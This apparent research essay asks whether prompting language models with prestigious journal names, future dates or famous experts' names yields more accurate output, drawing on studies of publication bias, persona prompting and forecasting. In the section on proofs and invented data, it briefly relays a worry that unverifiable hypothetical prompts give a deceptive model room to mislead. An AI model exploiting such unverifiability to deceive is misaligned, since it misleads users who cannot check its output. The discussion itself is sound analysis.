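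In *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science*, Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli (2008) compare scientific publishing to an auction of drilling rights. Each oil company estimates how much oil there is, and the company with the highest estimate bids the most, so the winner has usually overestimated. Prestigious journals likewise have few places and many submissions, and they may favour the most extreme results. The winning oil company overpays, whereas in science the harm from exaggeration falls on readers. Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their estimates suggest. Young and colleagues list a similar reform, in which someone would formally adjust the claims in prestigious journals downwards after publication. Their essay contains no new data, and they acknowledge that economists disagree about how much the winner's curse matters in real markets.

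### When acceptance is evidence of quality

A journal's name is useful evidence that a claim is true if the journal accepts true claims more readily than false ones. The odds that an accepted claim is true equal the odds among all submitted claims, multiplied by the acceptance rate for true claims and divided by the acceptance rate for false ones. The table applies this rule to three imaginary journals, assuming that 10% of the claims submitted to each are true.

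| How the journal chooses | Acceptance rate, true claims | Acceptance rate, false claims | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the work carefully | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Chooses by topic | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Prefers surprising claims | 10% | 20% | 5% |

All three journals reject most of what they receive, so a low acceptance rate is weak evidence of reliability. The third journal favors surprising claims, which makes what it publishes less reliable than what it receives, because false claims are often more surprising than true ones.

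A mathematics journal whose referees check each proof line by line would resemble the first journal, and so would a medical journal that requires large samples. With 800 people per group instead of 89, the standard error falls to 0.05. A treatment with a true effect of 0.20 would then produce an estimate above 0.50 only if the chance error exceeded six standard errors, which almost never happens. In the mixed field of 1,000 treatments, nearly all of the ten large effects would pass 0.50 and practically none of the small ones would, so striking results in that journal would be trustworthy.

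However, these checks apply only to papers that researchers submit. When a model writes an article under the journal's name, no referee has read the proof and nobody has recruited 1,600 patients. The name can still help if the model has learned that articles in this journal contain careful arguments or modest effect sizes, and writes accordingly, but any improvement can only come from what the model already knows or can work out.

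### Are papers in prestigious journals more reliable?

Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, reviewed studies that compared journals by impact factor, a measure based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Impact factor closely matches scientists' own rankings of journals. One of the studies, which fits the winner's curse well, covered 81 papers linking genes to psychiatric traits. Papers in higher-ranked journals had smaller samples and overestimated the links more.

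Other comparisons measured how careful the research was. Computer models of molecules published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* were significantly worse than average on a quality score that allowed for how difficult each molecule was. Among 2,671 papers on animal experiments, those in higher-ranked journals were less likely to report assigning animals to groups at random. In medicine, two studies found that higher-ranked journals met more criteria for good evidence, and two found no such link. Higher-ranked journals had fewer duplicated images, which are a possible sign of error or fraud.

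Retractions are more common in prestigious journals, but Brembs put little weight on them because they affect only about 0.05% of papers and a famous journal has more readers to notice mistakes. Brembs's most cautious conclusion was that a result's reliability does not depend on where it appears. The review is not systematic, and Brembs openly argues in it against ranking journals at all. *Corrigendum* (Brembs, 2018) corrected several errors in the review, including a sentence that gave the top journals' acceptance rates as their rejection rates.

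Other studies have mostly found weak links or none. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* compared the first reports of 663 associations, such as those between a gene and a disease, with later meta-analyses. A higher impact factor did not correlate with less exaggeration in any group of studies. It correlated with more exaggeration in three subgroups, but explained only 6% to 11% of the variation.

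Dougherty and Horne, who had found no link between citations and replication, also compared replication with impact factors. In their 190 replication attempts, findings from higher-impact journals replicated less often, but the evidence for a link was very weak, since the data were only 1.5 times as likely if there was a link as if there was none. In a much larger collection of significant test results, the estimated probability that an effect was real fell slightly across the range of impact factors, from about 90% to 87%. Higher-impact journals did, however, have slightly fewer reporting errors that changed whether a result was significant. In a subset of the replications, findings that other researchers had rated as more surprising tended to replicate less often and to come from slightly higher-impact journals. The evidence for both patterns was also weak, but they are what one would expect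 if these journals give up some reliability for novelty.

*Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* found that 15 of 18 articles reported more successes than their experiments should have produced. If an article contains five experiments that each have a 60% chance of detecting the effect, all five will succeed only about 8% of the time. When an article reports five successes out of five, the researchers may have been lucky, but they probably left out failures or adjusted their analyses. The study didn't compare *Science* with less prestigious journals, so it can't show that *Science* is worse.

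The replication results most favorable to prestigious journals come from clinical research. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) looked for replications of 89 studies of medical treatments, each with more than 2,000 citations. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had published 80 of them. Only 24 of the 89 had a suitable replication. Of those 24, 20 held up, and the original effects were on average 1.03 times as large as the later ones. However, for 17 of the 24, the "replication" was a meta-analysis, which usually included the original study and so was more likely to agree with it.

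These findings may reflect the type of study more than the journal, since 81 of the 89 were randomised trials. Young and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 49 highly cited papers on medical treatments, all from prominent journals. By 2005, later research had contradicted the results or shown them to be exaggerated in a quarter of the randomised trials, but in five of the six non-randomised studies. Knowing the study design would therefore have helped a reader judge these results far more than knowing that the journal was prominent.

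In the social sciences, well-known journals have a much poorer record. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate positive claims from 164 papers in 54 well-known journals. About half of the papers replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers chose only positive results to replicate, but a model that imitated the original papers would reproduce their larger effects.

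### Does naming a source make a model more accurate?

Even if prestigious journals were more reliable, their names might not improve a model's answers. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the closest tests, which used web addresses rather than journal names. The researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on documents that each began with the name of the source website, leaving out the names for the last tenth of training. They then put invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com for a science quiz, in front of test questions.

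Adding a web address to the prompt raised the average score on ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2 for the model trained with addresses, and from 55.7 to 55.8 for a model trained without them. The choice of address mattered more on one test of common sense, where the model trained with addresses got 54.7% right without an address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan (a forum known for offensive content) and 60.9% with that of a real trivia site.

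An invented website has no record of accuracy, so the model must have been responding to the words in the address. "Quiz" may suggest a page where correct answers follow questions. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports that models trained with addresses are easier to steer in general, including towards untruthful content. Gao and colleagues used multiple-choice tests and a very small model, so their results are weak evidence about whether a journal's name would make a large model more accurate about a new drug.

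Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, varied the prestige of cited journals and other venues across four levels. They presented seven models with true and false claims, with or without a citation, and measured how often the models' responses were factually wrong. Error rates differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points between the levels, and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. An invented citation to a top journal had about the same effect as one to an obscure journal. Changing the year of the citation changed error rates by at most two points.

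Simply adding a citation had a larger effect. Invented citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 points. In three of the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, they also lowered the error rate on false claims, so the citation seems to have made these models more likely to reject any claim it accompanied. That may have been partly reasonable, since a model that objected to a fake citation might have been marked wrong because the claim itself was true.

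The models may still be able to recognise prestige, even though they were indifferent to it in this test. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rating candidates gave journal prestige 5.7 times as much weight as institutional prestige. The journals compared were at opposite extremes of prestige, and the study measured the models' ratings, not their accuracy.

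Khurana and colleagues also varied only the source of a single claim. A user who puts a journal's name at the top of a page is asking the model to write a whole article, which could have a different effect. A literature search found no experiment that varied the journal, a future date or the citation count at the top of a document and then measured the accuracy of the resulting article. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) did put dates in prompts, for example telling GPT-4o that a passage came from a 1913 book, but it tested whether the continuation matched the style of the period.

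Such an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could give a model the methods of studies that finished after its training ended, and ask it to write the results section under the name of a famous journal, an obscure one or none. They could then compare the predicted effects with those found in large replications. If the famous name selected for striking results, the effects predicted under it would be larger but no closer to the truth.

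### Papers from the future

A paper from 2050 could contain decades of further research, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting one might let people use its insights early. But a model that has only seen text from the past may never really predict the future. Given a page dated 2050, it might write what someone today would write if they were pretending it was 2050.

Hubinger and colleagues found some signs of this when they asked an early GPT-3.5 model to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. But it was erratic, and might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report dated July of snow in New York. They concluded, without much confidence, that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They removed an example in which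 a future date seemed to produce a better attempt at solving alignment, after their tests convinced them that the effect wasn't clearly real. The model is now very old, and newer ones might behave differently.

They suggest two ways to train a model to predict the future. Developers could show it documents in chronological order, so that it always predicts text written later than anything it has seen. Or they could label every training document with its date and web address, so that users could supply a future date in the same format. This works only if the model treats the labels as genuine, so developers should never mislabel a training document.

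A model that tries to predict a famous future paper has to guess what scientists will discover, what journals will publish and what readers will celebrate. Models can learn something about publication and fame without knowing which discoveries are real. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), models learned to predict from short pitches in eight fields how prestigious a journal each research idea would reach. Publication and fame also depend on partly different factors. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found only a weak overlap between what influences a machine learning paper's review scores and what influences its citation count.

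Researchers have made some progress in predicting which ideas will work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained fairly small models to judge which of two ideas would score better on a benchmark, and they matched or outperformed leading models. But these models chose between ideas that people had already proposed, whereas a model prompted for a future breakthrough has to supply both the idea and the result.

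Suppose a model estimates a 25% chance that some drug will stop Alzheimer's disease by 2040. If one does, the model estimates a 20% chance that it will be drug A, the current favourite. Its overall estimate for drug A is therefore only 5%. A user then prompts the model with the title page of a landmark 2040 paper on the first drug to stop the disease. The abstract must name a drug, so the model might describe a trial of drug A in thousands of patients and report a tiny p-value.

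If the user sets the model to write its most likely text, it will name drug A every time, which could look like certainty. Sampling many abstracts would be more informative, because only about 20% of them would name drug A. But the samples wouldn't show that the model gives a 75% probability to no such drug existing by 2040, because the prompt assumes a breakthrough. To find that probability, the user would have to ask about the disease without that assumption.

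The famous paper could also be wrong. A trial celebrated in 2040 and refuted by a larger trial in 2045 fits the prompt as well as a real cure does. Asking instead for a textbook from 2060 would make a short-lived mistake less likely, because researchers should have found the error by then. But the model would still have no results from trials that nobody has run, so it could only give its best guess from the evidence available when its training ended.

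### Proofs and invented data

None of this matters much if the user can check the answer. A prompt for a future mathematics paper may be worth trying even if the model is usually wrong. Suppose one in 50 of its proofs is correct and a proof-checking program rejects the rest. Someone who generates 200 proofs then has about a 98% chance of getting at least one correct proof, and doesn't need to trust the journal or date in the prompt. A person still has to confirm that the program checked the statement they wanted to prove.

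An abstract about a future drug trial is different because the model has made up the patients. A reader can check that the percentages add up and that the p-value matches the reported numbers, but a careful fabrication would pass both tests. Someone would have to run 50 real trials to find out which of 50 invented ones was right. If the model can give good reasons to expect that a drug will work, a reader can check them against existing research, but the invented data add nothing to them.

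There is also no way to check whether the model has predicted its imaginary authors correctly. Hubinger and colleagues point out that when a situation is hypothetical, no real text from it exists to compare with the prediction. They worry that this would give a deceptive model more freedom in what it writes. An honest model could also be badly wrong about those authors without anyone noticing.

Many scientific documents fall between these two cases. A generated chemistry paper might give a recipe for a new compound and report a yield of 92%. The yield isn't evidence, because no one has made the compound, but a chemist can try the recipe.

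## Does a prompt for a renowned expert select good judgment?

Someone who wants a forecast can put a person's name at the top of the page instead of a journal's, for example a famous economist's name above the title "Where interest rates will go next year". They hope the model will forecast as well as the economist. This works only if famous people have good judgment and adding the name makes the model reproduce that judgment as well as the prose style.

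### How a reputation forms

Suppose 1,000 people forecast each year whether the stock market will rise or fall. A hundred of them are skilled and are right 70% of the time, and the other 900 are right 50% of the time. After five years, about 17 of the skilled forecasters and 28 of the others will have been right every time. So only 37% of those with perfect records are skilled, and their next calls will be right about 57% of the time. That is a little better than the 52% for all 1,000 forecasters, but much worse than five out of five suggests. Even after ten correct calls in a row, the next one would be right only about 65% of the time.

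This example assumes that everyone knows about every call, but a magazine profile usually mentions only the best ones. If each forecaster had made 20 calls, more than 99% of the unskilled forecasters would have at least five correct. A list of five successes that leaves out the failures is therefore almost no evidence of skill.

The economist Lawrence Summers correctly warned of high inflation. In *Harvard Professor Uses This One Weird Trick To Sound Smart*, the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of Summers, quotes headlines such as "Larry Summers Nailed Inflation". Summers also wrongly predicted that bringing inflation down would cost a great many jobs. Critics noticed this mistake, according to the Star Tribune's *Among economists, humility is in short supply*, so failures don't always disappear from the record.

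### When a correct bold call is a bad sign

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to what they have just heard predict them often and are sometimes right.

Suppose inflation averages 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each forecaster has their own estimate of next year's rate, which is typically off by one point. The best forecast is halfway between that estimate and the 2% average. A careful forecaster gives this figure, while a rash one reports the estimate unadjusted. If inflation turns out to be 4.5%, the rash forecaster had a 69% chance of predicting more than 4%, and the careful one had a 7% chance. The rash forecaster is ten times as likely to become famous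 for the call, but has twice the mean squared error over many years.

A third forecaster with excellent information, and a typical error of only a quarter of a point, would have had a 93% chance of predicting more than 4%. A correct bold call is therefore some evidence of insight, but if there are ten rash forecasters for every well-informed one, the rash forecasters will make about 88% of the two groups' correct calls.

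McKenzie and Amin (2002) defend giving people credit for bold predictions. Someone who is only guessing will rarely be right about something unusual, so a success is impressive. This reasoning works when each person makes one prediction and the audience hears all of them, as in one of their experiments, where 105 students imagined two classmates who each claimed to foresee the future and made a prediction about the next person to enter the room. The reasoning is much weaker when the audience learns of a forecaster only because a bold prediction came true.

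Denrell and Fang tested their argument in two laboratory experiments and on three years of economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell described the results in an interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, had the worst overall record, with forecasts that were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

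According to a post on the trading blog Daily Speculations, Denrell and Fang counted a call as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and success at such calls had a correlation of 0.53 with a forecaster's average error. The post objects that this correlation arises by construction, because anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will get some right and also have large errors. But that is largely Denrell and Fang's point about how people earn a reputation for foresight. The post's more serious objection is that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005. A few unusual quarters could decide who looked rash, and two bad rounds are weak evidence of one person's ability. The Wall Street Journal later congratulated Sohn and four others on forecasts they made in January 2024.

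### Fame and accuracy in scored forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem of forgotten failures by collecting forecasts in advance and scoring all of them. Over almost 20 years, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living answered 82,361 questions, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In a typical question, Collins writes in *Expert Political Judgment*, an expert might divide ten points among three outcomes according to how likely each was: economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

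Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* reports that in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts who were better known and more often quoted by the media tended to make less reliable forecasts. Accuracy also fell as self-confidence rose. This might be because journalists prefer guests who make firm, surprising predictions, although fame could also make people more confident.

These results don't mean that a user should prompt for an unknown amateur instead. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins stresses that the experts were bad at forecasting but other people were worse. Simple algorithms did better than the experts, which suggests that a statistical rule may be a better guide than either an expert or an amateur.

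A good reputation is better evidence of skill in fields where people get quick, clear feedback. Denrell contrasts trading shares with the Olympic 100 metres, which nobody wins by luck. A chess rating is also hard to earn by luck, because it counts every loss as well as every win. A forecaster's reputation can be good evidence too, if someone records how accurate the forecasts were. In a later project funded by the US intelligence community, Tetlock and colleagues identified the most accurate participants, whom they called superforecasters. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second year, and that accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. If the first year's results had been pure luck, the correlation would have been close to zero.

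Academics become famous for things other than good judgment. An economist, for example, can deserve a reputation for elegant theories and still be an ordinary forecaster. In *Predicting Experimental Results: Who Knows What?*, 208 academic experts forecast the results of 15 versions of an experiment, and those with more citations or a higher rank were no more accurate than the others.

### What a name can bring up

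When a document starts with a person's name, a base model predicts what usually follows that name. Much of this has little to do with judgment, such as the person's usual topics and style, which a model can learn from a few dozen articles. It can also copy the person's confidence, which may be far too high. Gaskell describes an analysis of 16,559 forecasts in which professional economists predicted figures such as economic growth. On average, they were 53% sure that they had picked the right range, but they were right less than a quarter of the time.

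Naming an expert may also lead the model to use more of what that person knew. If an economist wrote at length about bond markets, a model imitating them may use facts and arguments it would otherwise have left out. However, the training text doesn't include the economist's unpublished reasons for a forecast, or what they would learn from a phone call before writing the next one.

A faithful imitation of a person also includes their mistakes. According to a column in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the physicist Lord Kelvin argued that the Earth was between 20 million and 100 million years old. If a model continues a lecture by Kelvin on the Earth's age, it should give a figure in that range, even if it would correctly answer about 4.5 billion years when asked directly.

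Finally, the model might imitate the idealised figure from profiles and book jackets. Suppose an economist has made 200 predictions and got 110 of them right, and journalists keep retelling ten of the successes. If a model continues one of the economist's old columns, its predictions should be right about 55% of the time. If it continues a profile that begins "Once again, the critics were wrong", it should describe a bold prediction that came true. When the profile is dated next year, the model has to make up both the prediction and the event. The prompt has selected this story for being surprising, which leads to the same problem as the winner's curse.

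### Experiments with expert roles

Most experiments have tested generic roles, such as "You are an expert in biology". Early results conflicted. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) cites one 2024 study that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles and another that found better reasoning.

In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested nine assistant models on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Assigning an expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Narrow roles matched to the question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization, helped slightly more than broad ones. Each step towards a narrower speciality added about 0.8 percentage points to accuracy.

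Irrelevant details had larger effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models a name, such as Alexander or Fatima, or a favourite colour, such as green. Accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. For each task, they reported the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so chance would produce some drops. But a separate analysis of all the names and colours also found significant losses.

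Hu and colleagues found that expert roles reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. In another test, they asked Mistral-7B for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. With the role of a mathematics expert, it gave the number of outcomes that add up to less than 3 as nine, when there is only one. The roles did improve the style and format of many answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

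A role can also make an answer look more expert without making it more accurate. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers on a five-point scale. A generic expert role left the accuracy rating at 4.05, raised the rating for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the rating for clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Because another model rated accuracy, the ratings could miss errors that both models would make.

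The most favourable recent results come from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 mostly small or older models on seven benchmarks. In about two-thirds of cases, an expert role beat both a plain question and a question followed by "Let's think step by step". But they reported only the best combination of role and wording for each model and benchmark. Most models had at least six such combinations, compared with two ordinary prompts. If all eight prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, one of the six role prompts would come first 75% of the time.

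Some differences were too large to be due to chance, but they may not reflect better reasoning. Gemma3-12b's score on algebra questions with five options rose from 23% to 67% with an expert role. The score without the role was close to the 20% expected from guessing, so the model may have been writing answers that the marking program couldn't read. On a test of common sense, the same model's score fell from 85% to 51% with an expert role.

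Asking a model to play a less knowledgeable person seems to lower its accuracy more reliably than asking it to play an expert raises it. The largest Llama and Gemma models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested usually gave less accurate answers when the prompt described a less educated person. A model can easily leave out facts it has learned, but telling it that it is an expert doesn't teach it new ones.

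### An expert, a name or an instruction

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared expert roles with other instructions for forecasting in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended, adding different sentences to the same basic prompt. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, so they had plenty of room to improve. The table shows how some of the additions changed the score. Negative numbers mean better forecasts.

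| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| The role of a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| A warning against overconfidence | 0.000 |
| A request to start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| A request to reason in frequencies | −0.014 |
| A request for Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, only the harm from Bayesian reasoning was significant. Both requests about frequencies also passed a simpler test that treated all forecasts as independent. In a second experiment with two additional models, a longer superforecaster role changed the score by only −0.002, and combining the more promising prompts did not reliably improve it. Simply telling a model to be careful had no effect. Although all of these models are now old, the results suggest that asking for a step that good forecasters take, such as looking up the base rate, is more promising than asking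 the model to be a good forecaster.

None of these experiments used a renowned person's name. *Principled Personas* used first names that belonged to nobody in particular, so its results can't show how a model responds to the name of someone whose work it has read. Researchers could test this directly by pairing famous forecasters with little-known ones who had equally good scores and had published similar amounts. A model would then forecast new events under each name and under no name. If the famous names led to bolder forecasts that were no more accurate, the model would be drawing on the person's reputation more than their judgment.

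All of these experiments also used assistants. Post-training teaches an assistant to give knowledgeable answers by default, so an expert role can add little. A base model might continue a bare question about interest rates with a confused reply from a forum, so an expert's name could improve its answer much more. The base model might also copy the expert's errors more faithfully, since it hasn't been trained to correct them. Hu and colleagues use "base model" to mean an assistant without a role, so their figures don't show how an expert's name affects a model without post-training.

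### Outperforming the people who wrote the text

A model can be more accurate than any of the authors it learned from, because their separate mistakes can cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at a level of about 1500.

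Suppose players in some position choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six mistakes 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies also finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time, as if the players had voted.

Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the frequencies stay the same. At 0.5, each probability is squared, so the best move gets 0.16 and the six mistakes get 0.01 each. After rescaling, the best move's share is 73%. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model that reproduces the frequencies exactly can't outperform the best of the people it learned from. Their chess models outperformed the best players they learned from only at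 low temperatures.

The method fails if the players make the same mistake. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, a model that plays the most common move will fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues found no improvement in a model trained on players rated up to 1500, which they attribute to less variety in the games.

The benefit of averaging is an argument against prompting for a single expert. Someone who puts one economist's name at the top of a prompt is asking the model to imitate that person, including any consistent mistakes. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the average of all the experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts, and averaging just five helped a lot. A name could still help if it pointed the model to the right speciality. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists selecting the right skill as another way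 for a model to outperform its sources, alongside averaging out errors and generalising to new problems.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

If the errors of n forecasters have the same variance and an average correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With no correlation, 30 forecasters count as 30. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty such estimates are worth only 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. Similar training text could be responsible, but so could features of the questions themselves.

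Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't identify which one. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when models' errors are correlated like this, some error remains however many models vote. Choosing more varied models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups chosen for variety gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, though the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions.

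These experiments combined the answers of separate models, but the same arithmetic applies to the people whose writing trains a single model. Suppose 100 psychiatrists each estimate the effect of the older antidepressants from journal articles. The effect is 0.41 standard deviations in those articles but 0.31 in the FDA's files. If each psychiatrist also makes an independent error of about 0.10, averaging all 100 estimates reduces that error to about 0.01, so the result will be very close to 0.41. A single psychiatrist who happened to misread the articles and underestimate the effect could easily be closer to the truth.

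## Are registered reports, registries, meta-analyses and replications safer to condition on?

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone took from the same journals, but drawing on registered reports, trial registries, meta-analyses and replications might, because each avoids some of the selection behind ordinary articles. A user could put the header of a registered report at the top of a prompt, or have an assistant search for real documents of these kinds. How much either approach helps depends partly on which kinds of selection each type of document avoids.

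### Registered reports

A journal accepts a registered report before anyone knows the results, so editors can't reject the study for a null result, and researchers have less reason to leave it unwritten. Researchers also can't quietly switch to an outcome that worked, because the reviewers have already seen the plan.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain the difference.

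However, researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, because a promise of publication helps them most when they expect a null result. Registered reports would then contain more null results than ordinary articles even if ordinary journals published every study.

This could explain why 44% is so low, but not why 96% is so high. If psychologists tested only true hypotheses with 80% power, 80% of their tests would succeed. To reach 96% without any filtering, every hypothesis would have to be true and the average power would have to be 96%. A rate of 44% would require only that about half of the hypotheses were true, given 80% power. So filtering or flexible analysis probably explains much of the difference, but the comparison can't show how much.

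Some selection remains in registered reports. Editors can reject a plan because the question seems dull, and researchers can abandon a study after a journal has accepted the plan. Authors can make a null result sound promising in the abstract, and other scientists can ignore the result.

### Registries

Like the FDA's files, a trial registry can reveal unpublished trials and switched outcomes, because researchers enter each trial and its main outcome in advance.

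Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

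Unpublished failures probably don't explain the fall, because an increase in them would have made the published results look better. A more plausible explanation is that the earlier researchers had more freedom to choose which outcome to present as the main one. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a main outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If researchers had been free to present those measures as the main result, between 48% and 56% of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier 57%.

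Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change. Every registered trial was also a later trial, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. For example, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. Tougher comparisons are not a good explanation, because the share of trials that compared the treatment with a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%.

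These figures come from journal articles about registered trials, and the registry entries have other gaps. An entry written before a trial contains no results, and the sponsor may never add them. Researchers registered many of the older heart trials only after publishing the results, when they already knew which outcome had worked. Without the registration date, a registry number is therefore weak evidence that researchers chose the outcome in advance.

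Researchers can still change an outcome after naming it in advance, as happened in 11 of the older antidepressant trials. Registration prevents this only if somebody compares the article with the registry entry.

Even so, the published results of large registered trials can be mostly null. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials published in four leading medical journals between 2010 and 2025. In 25 of them (71%), the main outcome was not significant. A good predictor given such a journal's name and the design of a large fertility trial should therefore predict a null result, but it might predict a significant one if the same journal's name appeared above a small study with a surprising title.

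### Meta-analyses

A meta-analysis counts each study once, however often others have repeated its result. It also uses the reported numbers, which avoids the spin in abstracts, and its pooled estimate has less chance error than any single study. But it can't include results that nobody reported, and without them the pooled estimate is precise but wrong.

The treatment in the earlier example has a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations, but its significant results average 0.39. If journals publish only those results, a standard meta-analysis of ten papers will give an estimate of about 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.48. With a hundred papers, the interval narrows to between 0.36 and 0.42. Both intervals exclude the true effect, the second by a wider margin.

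*Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2019) checks psychology meta-analyses against large replications on the same topics. Many laboratories ran each replication to a plan fixed in advance, and the results were published regardless of outcome. The final version, published in 2020, covers 15 pairs. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of them, and the meta-analytic effects were almost three times as large on average. Three statistical corrections for publication bias made little difference.

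Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) argue in a reply, *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, that publication bias can't be the whole explanation. They recalculated 13 of the meta-analyses after excluding every significant result in the expected direction, as if publication bias had produced them all. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 62% of cases the recalculated effect was still larger than the replication's. This method assumes that selection depends only on significance, so it could miss cases where researchers inflated an estimate without making it significant.

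Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in effects. One replication tested whether imagining a friendly encounter with someone from another group makes people more willing to meet them. The original study asked non-Muslim British students about British Muslims. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites also asked about Muslims, although the sites were in nine countries with different local prejudices. The studies in the meta-analysis used groups that researchers had picked to suit each place, which could have produced larger effects.

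Lewis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.72 between the meta-analytic and replication estimates, so the meta-analyses were a fairly good guide to which effects were larger. On their line of best fit, a meta-analytic effect of 0.40 corresponds to a replication effect of about 0.14, and one of 0.80 to about 0.46. Dividing every meta-analytic estimate by three would therefore shrink the large effects too much, although 15 pairs are too few to estimate the line precisely.

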